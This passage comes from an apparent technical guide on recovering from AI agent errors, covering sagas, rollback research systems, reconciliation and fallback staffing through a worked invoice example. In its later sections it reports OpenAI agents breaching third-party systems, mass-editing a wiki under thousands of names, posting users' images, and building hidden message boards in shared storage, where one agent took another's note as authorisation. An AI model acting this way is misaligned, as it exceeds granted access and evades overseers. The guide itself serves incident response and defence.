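In the "Prepare" stage, developers should build mechanisms to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly, and write a policy that links defined scenarios to responses, with software to enforce it. Where possible, they should discard infrastructure after one use, so that a stopped agent's messages and jobs have fewer places to survive. They should also have criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, run drills, and give outsiders a way to report problems. Under such criteria, the alert of 27 June would probably have counted as at least a near miss, and the on-call staff would have had a written rule to apply.

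Johnson adds that, under the guidance, executives should be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. That suits a restart or a long suspension, when there is time to inform them. Involving them in the first pause would bring back the delay of waking the finance director, so an operator who adopts the practices should let the person on duty pause first and tell the executives afterwards.

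The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, although the NSA (2026) encourages every organisation that uses such systems to adopt it. The guidance also defines a control incident fairly narrowly, as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. Actions that an attacker induced, for instance by planting instructions in a web page, don't count as uninstructed.

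The invoice run probably falls outside this definition, because the agent did the job it was given, using a list that was wrong. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) describes a broader category at NIST for harm from misuse or malfunction, for which NIST planned separate recommendations. Until operators have that guidance, they should add ordinary errors to their own lists of reasons to stop.

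## Undoing what the agent did

Once the invoice agent has stopped and the bank has suspended the queue, the company can start to reverse the damage. It has to restore the records it can to a chosen earlier point, and choose a compensating action for each payment and email.

### How far back to go

Returning to the last checkpoint before the failure showed may not remove the fault, which may have entered the run much earlier. Wang, Wen and colleagues located the step where the fault entered in each of their 95 failed runs. In the 88 runs from their main collection, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the failure showed was 67% of the run's length. In a run of 100 steps, that would mean a fault at step 18 that showed at about step 85.

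These figures need some caution. The study counted a failure as showing only when the run gave its final answer or ended, so an attentive observer might have noticed it much earlier. An AI model, Claude, also did all the annotation. People had already marked the step in those 88 runs whose correction would have prevented the failure, which allows one partial check of Claude's work. Claude placed the origin at the same step in 40 runs, earlier in 37 and later in 11. When Claude's step was earlier, the plan or a list of supposed facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the agent acted on it at the step people had marked.

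The operator should therefore return to a point before the fault, which requires checkpoints that go back that far. In the 29 longest-running cases, all from the Magentic-One system, the median distance from fault to failure was 18 steps; the longest in the study was 126. A harness that keeps only the last 20 checkpoints, as Hermes does by default, would be close to its limit in a typical case.

Somebody has to trace a known error back through the journal to the input or belief that produced it. The record often contains the answer. In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on that evidence in only seven.

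If nobody knows when the fault began, the company can find the first affected invoice with a binary search. It checks the middle entry, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and repeats this until one invoice is left, which takes about nine checks for 440 invoices. Each check has to look for something that every affected entry shares, such as the version of the supplier list. Checking whether the payment was correct would mislead the company, because 85% of the payments made from the corrupted list were correct.

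Even a well-chosen restore point doesn't help if the fault comes straight back, as it would have in 56 of the 95 runs. The agents tried to recover on their own in 34 runs, usually by replanning or retrying, but never fully removed the error. Typically an agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had led to the mistake.

The invoice company should go back to the moment before invoice 181 and replace the corrupted list with the previous version. It then has to correct the restored plan, which shows 180 invoices done although the agent has processed 440. Otherwise the next agent to use the plan could pay 221 suppliers a second time.

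### Knight Capital: when the older version was worse

Restoring an earlier state can also do harm if that state has its own fault. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million this way on 1 August 2012, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran its order router, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg years earlier but never deleted it. On the eighth server, flagged orders started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because it no longer detected when it had bought or sold enough.

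While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too, and the losses grew faster. Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had led to some 4 million trades.

Removing the latest change is normally a sensible response to a new fault. It failed at Knight because the staff restored the old code while incoming orders were still in the new form. They were also trying out fixes while the system was still trading, and the SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide them through such an incident. If they had cut off incoming orders first, the rollback would have cost far less.

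The same can happen with an agent if its operator restores an old prompt or tool but leaves the surrounding systems unchanged. The operator should test the restored version on one or two cases, with all external actions blocked, before relying on it.

### Sagas

For effects that nobody can restore, most agent systems borrow a method from databases. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, wanted to run jobs lasting hours without locking records that other users needed. Their solution was to divide a long job into a saga, a sequence of small transactions that each have a compensating transaction:

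1. Write the job as steps *T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ*, each of which commits by itself.
2. Give each step *Tᵢ* a compensating step *Cᵢ*.
3. Run the steps in order and log each one when it commits.
4. If all the steps commit, the saga is complete.
5. If the saga has to stop after step *Tⱼ*, run *Cⱼ, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₁*.

The job then ends either with all of *T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ* in effect or with the history *T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁*. The compensations run in reverse order because later steps often rely on earlier ones. If an agent opens a customer account and then charges it, someone has to refund the charge before closing the account.

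A compensation can fail, for instance because the bank's service is down. The system should then retry it if it is safe to repeat. If several attempts fail, a person has to take over, with a record of which compensations have already run. Meanwhile, the system can continue with any compensations that don't depend on the failed one.

In a saga, as in any other job, steps that can't be undone should come last. This order protects against another step failing, but not against sending something that was wrong from the start.

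Each step of a saga commits immediately, so other users don't have to wait, but they can act on a result that the saga later reverses. Suppose a purchasing clerk copies a supplier's new bank details into a contract at 22:15, and the saga restores the old details in the supplier's record after midnight. The contract still contains the new details, and the saga has no way to alert the clerk.

Agents create two further problems. A saga starts compensating when a step fails, but every step of the invoice run succeeded, so somebody has to notice the fault and start the compensation. The operator also has to decide how much work belongs in one saga. If each invoice is its own three-step saga, the company can reverse only the 39 wrong invoices, whereas compensating the whole night as one saga would reverse all 440, including 401 correct ones.

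### Reversing the 39 wrong invoices

| What the agent did | Number | Compensation | If that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queued a payment that is still at the bank | 12 | Cancel it before midnight | Treat it as released |
| Queued a payment that the bank has released | 27 | Ask the bank to recall it | Ask the recipient to return the money |
| Changed the supplier's record | 39 | Restore the saved copy | Ask the supplier for the right details |
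| Emailed the supplier | 39 | Send a correction | Telephone |

The company should cancel the 12 payments first, because those cancellations have a deadline, then request the 27 recalls, restore the records and write to the suppliers. The corrections go last because each one should tell the supplier what has happened to the payment. In a strict saga they would go first, because the email was the last step for each invoice. Reverse order is a good default, but the order also has to account for deadlines and for compensations that depend on one another.

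If the company can't identify the 12 wrong payments by midnight and the bank can't extend the suspension, it is probably best to cancel all 80 queued payments and requeue the 68 correct ones later. At an average of $1,000 each, that delays $68,000 of correct payments to keep $12,000 from going to the wrong accounts.

The recalls are much less certain to succeed. Rubrik sells a tool that rewinds agents' changes to files and databases, but one of its managers, Devvret Rishi, warned in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) that one-way transactions such as bank transfers are harder to undo. The company using the agent should request all 27 recalls immediately, since a recipient can spend the money at any time, and should make the corrections without waiting for answers.

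The company still owes money to the 39 suppliers. If it sends the replacement payment for invoice 412 with the old idempotency key, the bank may treat it as a repeat of the cancelled payment and pay nothing. Each replacement payment needs a new key, and the journal should link the replacement to the payment it replaces.

### Building compensation into the agent

Several research systems automate parts of this work. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies the saga to plans written by language models, and *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) uses a log of tool calls to compensate for an agent's actions. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that repair cloud services and undo any repair that makes matters worse. Two newer systems hold back external actions until the work has passed a check. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026)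 does this for groups of related actions, and *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does it for a whole task.

| System | When it decides whether to undo | What it does about an action with no inverse |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | When a step fails | Has no remedy |
| RAC | When a step fails | Assumes the action had no effect |
| STRATUS | After each batch of up to 20 commands | Refuses it, or substitutes a reversible action |
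| Atomix | At the end of a group of related actions | Holds it until then |
| Cordon | At the end of the task | Holds it until then |

SagaLLM has a model write the whole plan in advance, including a compensation for each step, and plan again if something unexpected happens. RAC lets the agent decide each step as it goes and records every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally compensates all the completed calls in reverse order. It takes the compensations from the developer's settings or the tool's own description. If neither contains one, it gets one from a language model.

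Perera and colleagues tested RAC and SagaLLM three times each on three tasks with failures that the instructions hadn't mentioned. RAC succeeded in eight of its nine runs and SagaLLM in four. An ordinary LangGraph agent failed all nine, and one with added recovery instructions succeeded in three. In a separate run without limits, SagaLLM replanned ten times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. If those had been refunds or cancellations in a live system, the recovery would have caused a second incident.

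This is weak evidence that RAC is better than SagaLLM. RAC's creators could not get SagaLLM's published code to work and received no reply from its developers, so they tested their own modified version. In the task most like a real rollback, the agent had to book flights for three people, and then cancel the first two bookings because the third always failed. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but no system succeeded in any of its three runs with the stronger GPT-5.4.

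RAC also has gaps that matter for the invoice company. It reverses everything the agent did, including the work it did correctly. In its published algorithm, the rollback stops and reports an error as soon as one compensation fails, so one refused recall could leave other payments unreversed. If it finds no compensation for the email tool, it treats the emails as harmless. Perera and colleagues explain that raising an error whenever a tool lacks a compensation would block many harmless calls, such as printing a line of text. An operator can avoid this by listing the tools that have no effects and having the system report any other tool that lacks a compensation.

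### Undoing whatever makes things worse

STRATUS decides whether to undo by measuring the health of the service it is repairing. Before each batch of commands, it records the current state and calculates a severity score:

*severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × lost capacity*

The weights *w₁*, *w₂* and *w₃* reflect how serious each problem is. After the batch, STRATUS keeps the changes if the score is no higher than before. If the score has risen or the service has crashed, an undo agent reverses the recorded changes, starting with the latest. In one example, an attempt to install a faulty software version raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. The agent can then try another repair.

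STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two sets of cloud-repair tests. The tests used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, which are now old models. Chen, Pan and colleagues attribute much of STRATUS's success on complex problems to the chance to undo and retry.

The guarantee depends on conditions that cloud services often meet. Many cloud platforms can return to a recorded configuration, and STRATUS rejects any action that can't be undone. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Only one agent may make changes at a time, because a second one could alter the state the undo is meant to restore.

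The rule also works only if the fault changes the severity score. A payment to the wrong account triggers no technical alert, so the score would stay the same and the rule would keep all 260 suspect invoices. The company would need a score that counts business errors, such as payments to accounts that don't match the finance department's list.

### Holding effects until a check has passed

Atomix carries out reversible actions immediately and compensates for them later if necessary. It holds irreversible actions, such as sending an email, and tells the agent that they are queued. When a group of related actions is complete, Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same records can still arrive. It then either releases the held actions, or discards them and compensates for those already carried out, in reverse order of dependency. It lists anything it couldn't reverse for the operator.

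Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery by giving each method 30 simulated retail tasks and making 30% of tool calls go wrong. Atomix completed 17 tasks (57%) with no leftovers or duplicates. Replaying from a checkpoint, a much simpler technique, did almost as well with 16 tasks (53%), so Atomix had no clear advantage over it on this test. The other methods, including ordinary sagas, managed between 0% and 7%.

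The difference appeared with irreversible actions. In 500 trials, the system had to abandon a task before sending an email.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga with compensation | 400 |
| Replay from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool wrongly classed | 300 |

Every method delivered all the emails it should have. Two older transaction methods also let no wrong email through, but they needed more code for each tool. Atomix can't hold an action that its operator has labelled reversible, so its results depend heavily on classifying the tools correctly, as the last row shows.

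Holding an action also helps only if a person or an automated check blocks it before release. If each invoice were a separate group, Atomix would send the payment and email for each one within about 30 seconds, because every step had succeeded. Atomix lets the operator add a check before release, such as comparing each account number with the finance department's list. In the invoice example, that check would stop the wrong payments.

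Cordon applies the same idea to an entire task. It makes the agent's file changes in a shadow copy, holds external actions in an outbox, and tracks which earlier results each action drew on. At the end, it checks everything together and either releases or discards it all. This can reveal problems that no single step shows, such as a secret key that the agent reads in a log and later includes in a summary for a team chat.

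Chen, Dong and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful action. Cordon stopped all 45 before the action took effect, while versions of existing defences stopped 14. The researchers built the workflows around five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so the result doesn't show how Cordon would handle an error nobody had anticipated.

A smaller test is more useful to anyone who relies on Git to undo an agent's work. The researchers ran 15 trials with scripted failures, undid each one and checked whether the task could continue. Cordon passed all 15. Git's restore and reset commands passed none, because they left behind files that Git wasn't tracking. Adding Git's clean-up command raised that to 12, and the other three failed because Git didn't restore changed file permissions.

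If the invoice company had run the whole night as one Cordon task, no payment or email would have left before 06:00, so none would have needed recalling. But rejecting the task would also have discarded the 401 sound invoices. Smaller groups preserve more good work but release their effects sooner, which leaves less time to find a fault. The company could have avoided both problems by treating each invoice as its own group and holding all releases until the morning check suggested earlier.

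### What users report

*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) is a survey of public evidence, up to 9 November 2026, of recovery in 50 agent systems (26 coding harnesses, 12 other systems for running agents, and 12 research systems). It covers 128 reports of people using a recovery mechanism on real work. Of these, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and 10 were unclear.

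| Mechanism | Reports | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Logs | 25 | 7 |

These figures are not failure rates, because nobody knows the total number of attempts. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users was GitHub issues, where people mostly write when something has broken and have little reason to mention an undo that worked. The survey also recorded at most one outcome for each mechanism in each system, so the 15 rollback reports represent 15 products, regardless of how often people used rollback in each.

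AI agents did the initial coding, and Hapuarachchi checked every final label. He also helped develop RAC, so he has some interest in showing that existing products lack compensation, but that finding is easy to check. None of the 26 coding harnesses offers a way to compensate for an agent's external effects, and neither do the 12 other systems in use. Two of those can clean up their own writes when a later step fails, but not what an agent has done elsewhere. Three of the 12 research systems have tested compensation, and the survey found no public report of anyone using it in practice. For now, a company like the one in the invoice example would have to write its own compensations.

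Individual users have reported two problems with undo commands. One user of Aider, a coding agent, undid a bad edit and lost their own uncommitted work too. A user of Kilo Code, another coding agent, found that its revert function undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents. Saving a copy of the current state before any rollback would protect against the first problem, and comparing the result with the journal would reveal the second.

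Logs were the only mechanism in the survey that never failed outright, because people could read them to work out what had happened and repair it themselves. The comparison with rollback isn't entirely fair, since a log can't make a repair worse. Still, the result suggests that an operator with limited time should make sure the logs are complete before building an automatic undo.

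## Establishing what is true now and repairing it

The invoice company used the agent's journal to plan its cancellations, recalls and corrections. The journal records the requests the agent sent to other systems and the responses it received, but those systems may now be in a different state. Reconciliation means determining the current state of every affected system and bringing the systems back into agreement.

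The journal can be wrong or incomplete in several ways. A reply can go missing, as the bank's did for invoice 440. Other replies are provisional. A bank may accept a payment at 23:25 and reject it at midnight because the account is closed, and a mail server may accept an email that it later fails to deliver. A colleague may have changed a record after the agent did. The journal can also lack detail, for instance when it lists the command that ran a script but not the 50 records the script changed.

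*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, distinguishes the request an agent sends, the change the other system saves, and the result the task called for. Three requests may produce one saved change or three. A payment may be saved but go to the wrong recipient, leaving the supplier unpaid. The agent's own log reliably records only the requests.

### The reconciliation procedure

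1. **List every intended effect.** The 260 suspect invoices give 780 effects, because each has a record update, a payment and an email. The list should also include the cancellations and recalls that staff have requested since the stop.
2. **Ask each external system what it holds.** The company asks the bank for every payment that carries the run's number, the supplier database for its current records and their history, and the mail server for its delivery log. It notes the time of each answer.
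3. **Look for effects missing from the list.** Someone searches the same systems for changes that the journal doesn't contain.
4. **Sort the effects** into confirmed, absent, duplicated and unknown.
5. **Compare the confirmed effects with an independent source**, such as the bank details printed on the invoice.
6. **Repair, then ask again.** Staff reread each item just before they change it, record the repair in the journal, and check afterwards that the system holds the right result.

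| State | What the bank's list contains | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | One payment for the invoice | Keep it if it is correct; otherwise cancel or recall it |
| Absent | No payment, and the request can no longer arrive | Pay from checked details if the invoice is still due |
| Duplicated | Two or more payments for the invoice | Keep one correct payment and cancel or recall the others |
| Unknown | No clear answer yet | Wait and ask again |

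"Confirmed" means only that the effect exists. Nearly all of the 39 wrong payments would fall into that group, so the comparison in step 5 is necessary. The company also has to match the payments one by one, because even if the journal and the bank both list 260, one payment could be missing and another duplicated.

An empty search result is weak evidence that an action, such as a payment, didn't go through. The request may still be on its way, or the search may be reading a copy of the database that is a few minutes old. The company can conclude that the payment didn't go through once it has blocked late requests, or waited longer than any request could take, and then searched again.

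Step 3 matters most when an agent has had broad access. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The agents had used more than 3,700 names, so a search for one known account would have missed almost everything. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud, however, so it helps to search by network address, time and unusual volume as well as by account.

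External records have gaps too. A report on OpenAI's status page says that OpenAI had to reconstruct an audit log of account changes from other databases. The reconstructed entries don't show who made each change, and for some kinds of event only the latest change survives. If the supplier database had the same gaps, it might show that an account number had changed to …9902 but not whether the agent or a clerk had changed it. The missing information would then have to come from the journal.

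### When the reply never arrives

UndoBench tests the problem of invoice 440 directly. Each trial runs a task twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a fault. In the main study, the fault was a lost acknowledgement, meaning that a simulated service made the change but its reply never reached the agent. A run counted as recovered only if the task ended correctly, with no effect missing or duplicated.

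Across 2,880 pairs of runs, the agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When the normal run succeeded, they recovered from the lost reply in the paired run only 46.7% of the time. The simplest response, naive retry, repeats a failed call up to three times, and it produced duplicate effects in 53.3% of its trials.

The main study used small Llama models with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. Sah and colleagues then repeated the tests with two larger commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. These completed 79.2% of normal runs, but with naive retry they recovered in only 21.5% of trials and produced duplicates in 58.4%.

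| Response to a lost reply | Recovered, small models | Recovered, larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | 42.8% | 21.5% |
| Use a local journal | 43.9% | 21.9% |
| Repeat with an idempotency key that some servers honour | 53.5% | 33.2% |
| Repeat with an idempotency key that every server honours | Not tested | 97.2% |

The local journal hardly helped because it recorded only the agent's side of the exchange. It didn't show whether the change had gone through in the other system, so recovery usually meant repeating the call. Journals can still help with recovery, but somebody has to compare them with the external systems.

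Idempotency keys, the labels that let a server recognise a repeated request, worked only where the server honoured them. In the main study, the server did so on three of the 12 tasks, and on those the agents always recovered and never duplicated anything. Three more tasks were safe without keys, because a repeat overwrote the same value or the database refused it. The other six had no protection, and on five of them every trial produced a duplicate even though the agent had attached a key.

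With only 12 tasks, the overall advantage of partly supported keys could be due to chance. The effect of full support is much clearer. When every server honoured the keys, the larger models produced no duplicates, and most of the few remaining failures occurred because the model returned an empty or invalid response before calling any tool. An operator can't add key support to a bank's servers, so it has to find out before deployment whether the bank provides it.

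The keys also have to distinguish separate actions that look alike. UndoBench builds each key from the task and the details of the call, so it treats two identical calls within one task as one. A supplier owed two separate payments of $1,140 would receive only the first, unless the details included the invoice number.

Repeating a call is harmless when the first request never took effect. When Sah and colleagues triggered the fault before anything had changed, naive retry with the larger models recovered 78.4% of the time, with no duplicates in any trial whose normal run had succeeded. But a timeout can look the same to the agent whether or not the request took effect, so it makes sense to check before repeating the call. On four tasks where the reply was lost, checking first raised recovery from 43.1% to 75.0%.

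Checking was much less effective when the fault interrupted a multi-part change. It recovered 25.9% of those runs, all in one cloud task where the agent could see that a new service already existed and move on to the next step. The other methods recovered none. In a storage task, a half-finished upload didn't appear in the results of the agent's query, so the agent uploaded the data again. In a Git task, a leftover lock file blocked the repair. The exact percentages matter less than the reasons for failure because the researchers added checking after the main study and simulated all the services, with one fault per run.

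For invoice 440, the company should ask the bank whether it has a record of a payment with the key *invoice-440-payment*. If it does, the payment's state is confirmed and staff can check the account number. If it doesn't, the company shouldn't simply resend the request, because the details came from the corrupted list.

It is better to wait until the old request can no longer arrive, then pay from checked details with a new key. If nobody at the bank can answer before morning, the payment's status stays unknown overnight. The supplier gets the money a few hours late, which is a smaller problem than trying to recover a second $1,000.

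### Restoring a record that somebody has since edited

Even when the company knows exactly what the agent changed, undoing those changes can do further damage. Suppose staff begin restoring the 39 wrong supplier records at 10:00 the next morning. By then colleagues have edited six of them, and putting back the saved copies would erase those edits.

*Can You Undo It?* tests this on four small text files, using three ways to undo an agent's edit. The first always restores the saved copy. The second restores it only if the file hasn't changed since the agent's edit. The third is a three-way merge, which compares the file before the agent's edit, right after it, and now to tell the agent's changes from later ones. It reverses the agent's changes where they don't overlap with the later ones.

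| What happened after the agent's edit | Saved copy | Saved copy, only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague's edit lost | Left for a person | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| A colleague edited the same line | Colleague's edit lost | Left for a person | Left for a person |

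All four files gave the same results. The edits happened one after another, so the tests don't cover what happens if a colleague saves the file during the restoration.

The paper's database and Git tests show the same problem in less obvious forms. In the database, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also erased the other person's row. In Git, a command meant to undo the agent's commit removed a colleague's later commit instead. After an undo, someone therefore needs to check both that the agent's mistake is gone and that everyone else's later work is still there.

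For a database, a conditional update can do much of this. The instruction for invoice 412 would be "set this supplier's account to …4471 if it is still …9902". If a clerk has changed the number, the condition fails and the clerk's value stays. In the paper's tests, conditional updates restored the old value when nobody had edited the row, even if someone had edited a different row, and left the row alone if it had changed.

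The company can apply the condition to the bank details instead of the whole record. It can then handle four of the six edited records automatically.

| Wrong records | Edit since the agent's change | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | None | Restore the saved copy |
| 4 | Another field, such as a telephone number | Restore the old bank details and keep the edit |
| 2 | The bank details | A person decides |

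A person has to decide the last two because the software can't determine why the details changed. One clerk may have phoned the supplier and entered the correct account, while another may have copied the wrong one from a payment report. That person should ask the clerk, then confirm the account number with the supplier using contact details from before the run.

A merge can also combine fields that don't belong together. If a clerk noticed the new account and changed the currency to match, restoring only the old account number would pair it with the wrong currency. The company should treat the account number, bank, country and currency as one item, and send the record to a person if any of them has changed.

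### Rewind, repair, replay

Repairing records one at a time becomes impractical when many people have kept using a system for days after a fault. Brown and Patterson proposed a more general method for their email store, which is to *rewind* the whole system to before the fault, *repair* the fault, and *replay* what users have done since.

The replay works because the store logs what users wanted, such as delivering a message or moving it to a folder, instead of the resulting changes on disk. The same request can then have a different, correct result on the repaired system. If a virus filter was missing, the operator can rewind, install it and replay the week's mail through it, and users keep the folders they have organised in the meantime. Some users will find a message they have already read is gone, and Brown and Patterson compensate by leaving them an explanation.

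The invoice company could use this on its supplier database. It would rewind to 21:30, remove the corrupted list and replay the staff's edits but not the agent's. It would have to stop the replay from reaching the bank and the mail server, or payments and emails might be sent again.

RETRO, a system by Kim and colleagues for repairing a computer after a break-in, made the method more selective. It records which programs read and wrote which files. To undo an unwanted action, it restores the files that action changed and reruns only the later actions that the change affected. It skips a rerun if the input would be the same as before. The recording slowed the tested workloads by 35% to 127%.

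*Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) describes Warp, which extends this to websites. Warp keeps old versions of database rows and records what users did in their browsers, so an administrator can apply a security fix as if it had been in place all along. Nobody has to find the attack first. Warp reruns the requests the fix would have affected and prompts users about conflicts it can't resolve.

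A similar approach would suit the invoice run. The company could check every payment from that night to see whether the account matches the finance department's list. It should do this without rerunning the agent.

Neither system can repair a service that somebody else runs. *Asynchronous Intrusion Recovery for Interconnected Web Services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) describes Aire, which lets services send repair messages to one another. After correcting its own records, a service can send another a message to delete or replace an earlier request. The receiving service can accept or reject the message, and a service that is offline can make its repair later. This is close to what an agent's operator needs, but both services have to support it. An ordinary bank doesn't, so the operator has to telephone the bank or submit a recall form.

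### Memory that still contains the error

If the agent keeps notes between runs, its next run can make the same wrong payments even after the company has corrected every supplier record. Ding and colleagues point out that a bad memory written in one session can stay inactive and affect an action much later. An old summary can also override fresh evidence because the agent's search ranks it higher. The invoice agent might have noted that a supplier "now banks at …9902", or that version 8 is the list to trust.

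Deleting those two notes may not be enough, because the agent may have copied their content into a summary or turned it into a saved procedure for updating suppliers. The repair should cover everything the agent derived from the corrupted list, which is possible only if each memory is stored with its source and time. Without that information, the safest choice is to discard all memories written since 21:30, including any useful ones.

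Memory that several agents share is harder to clean. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how its agents came to use Artifactory, a service for installing software packages, as a message board. Typically, one agent left a note somewhere as a memory aid, and others found it and realised they could communicate there. OpenAI erased the messages when it rebuilt the service in early July, but by 8 July agents had created a new board by writing messages in folder names.

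Agents could also mistake the notes for permission. One agent had stopped because it doubted it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent wrote "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. An operator should therefore search shared storage for instructions and approvals as well as wrong facts, and remove the agents' write access to it before restarting them. Approvals should come through a channel that agents can't write to.

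### Outputs that other people have used

Correcting the supplier records doesn't correct copies already made from them. Between 21:30 and the repair, the purchasing clerk may have put wrong bank details into a contract, and an overnight job may have sent all 440 records to the accounting system. The company should use access logs, scheduled exports and the sent folders of the staff involved to list every person and system that read the affected records in that period. It should then send each of them the specific correction, because a general warning that "some supplier data may be wrong" would leave every recipient to repeat the reconciliation.

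Operators cannot always delete every copy of what an agent has posted online. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026), in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, reported for Reuters on 25 September that OpenAI's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Most had been taken down, and OpenAI was asking the hosting companies to remove the rest, but visitors may already have saved copies.

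### OpenAI's review of its agents' logs

The same report shows how large a reconciliation can become when nobody knows which systems the agents reached. Two months after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was still going through its agents' logs and said the work would take months more. About 100 people had some role in investigating the break-in alone, and that investigation turned up evidence of other incidents. One person briefed on the review estimated that OpenAI had found roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September, and the number was still rising.

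By early October, OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian, puts the cost at more than $500,000 a day. Three months at that rate would cost over $45 million.

OpenAI's position was unusually difficult because its agents had reached systems they weren't meant to reach, and no one had a list of intended effects to start from. The invoice company's position is easier, because its journal for the whole night is 18 MB and nearly every effect in it is at one bank, one database or one mail server. Still, the review gives a reason to log external effects separately from an agent's other actions, so that the people cleaning up can search the shorter list first.

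The review also supports asking outsiders. Seetharaman and colleagues found that outside researchers, not OpenAI, had uncovered many of the incidents, some of them months later. Reuters had earlier reported that OpenAI's lawyers discouraged investigators from extending the Hugging Face inquiry to other incidents, which OpenAI denies. Whoever sets the limits of a review should record what it left out, so that nobody later assumes the unsearched systems were unaffected.

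### Telling outsiders

OpenAI notified affected organisations as it found them instead of waiting for the review to end. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company began with cases where its models might have bypassed security controls, made a service less available or otherwise harmed a site. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

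OpenAI still caused trouble by notifying the Australian government late and through a general inbox. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI discovered in August that its agents had broken into a government health data portal in June. The company emailed the government on 10 September. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive that this was unacceptable. In another case, Bot Mutiny reports, OpenAI found on 29 September that agents had accessed a New South Wales government website in June, and it informed the state after a 48-hour review.

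Two days of checking is reasonable to avoid a false alarm, but the checking came at least three months after the access. By then the recipient of a notice may have deleted the logs it needs to investigate. The operator can send an early notice stating what it has confirmed and what it is still checking, and correct it later. The notice should go to a named person who can act on it, and include the times, accounts and network addresses that person needs to search their own systems.

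The invoice company has fewer people to tell. Besides the 39 suppliers, it should tell anyone who received the wrong records. If it cancelled the whole queue, it should also warn the 68 suppliers with correct details that their payments will be late.

An unexpected email about bank details and a missing payment looks like a common kind of fraud, so the company should word its message to suppliers carefully and not ask anyone to send account numbers by email. For the two disputed records, and for any supplier who doubts the message, a member of staff should call a number the company held before the run began.

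## Handing the unfinished work to people

After the company repairs the suspect invoices, it still has 760 that the agent never reached. It shouldn't restart the agent until it understands the fault, but it has promised to pay its suppliers within two days. Whether it can keep that promise depends on its fallback capacity, which is how much of the agent's work people or simpler systems can take over, and how soon. A company can estimate this before it runs the agent.

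### Sizing the job

The estimate divides each kind of leftover work by the rate at which one person can do it:

*clerk-hours = invoices to process ÷ processing rate + invoices to check ÷ checking rate*

Suppose a clerk can process 12 invoices an hour from scratch, or check 30 that the agent has already processed. The 760 untouched invoices would take 63.3 hours and the 260 suspect ones 8.7, for a total of 72 hours. Five clerks working eight hours a day would finish in 1.8 working days, just inside the deadline.

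That leaves a margin of eight hours out of 80. If one clerk is ill, the other four need 2.25 days. The estimate also leaves out repairs. If each of the 39 wrong invoices takes 15 minutes of restoring, telephoning and paying again, that adds nearly ten hours, and the company misses the deadline even with all five clerks at work.

The rates are the weakest part of the estimate. The company should measure them by timing clerks on real invoices, with only the tools they would have after a stop. Clerks who haven't paid an invoice by hand for a year will probably be slower. The time of the stop also matters, because nobody starts until 08:00 after a stop at 23:40, and after a stop on a Friday night, a deadline that counts weekends would pass before any clerk arrived.

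### When work keeps arriving

The 1.8 days assume that no new invoices come in. If the company receives another 1,200 every working day and the agent stays off, the backlog follows a simple rule:

*backlog after t days = starting backlog + (daily arrivals − daily capacity) × t*

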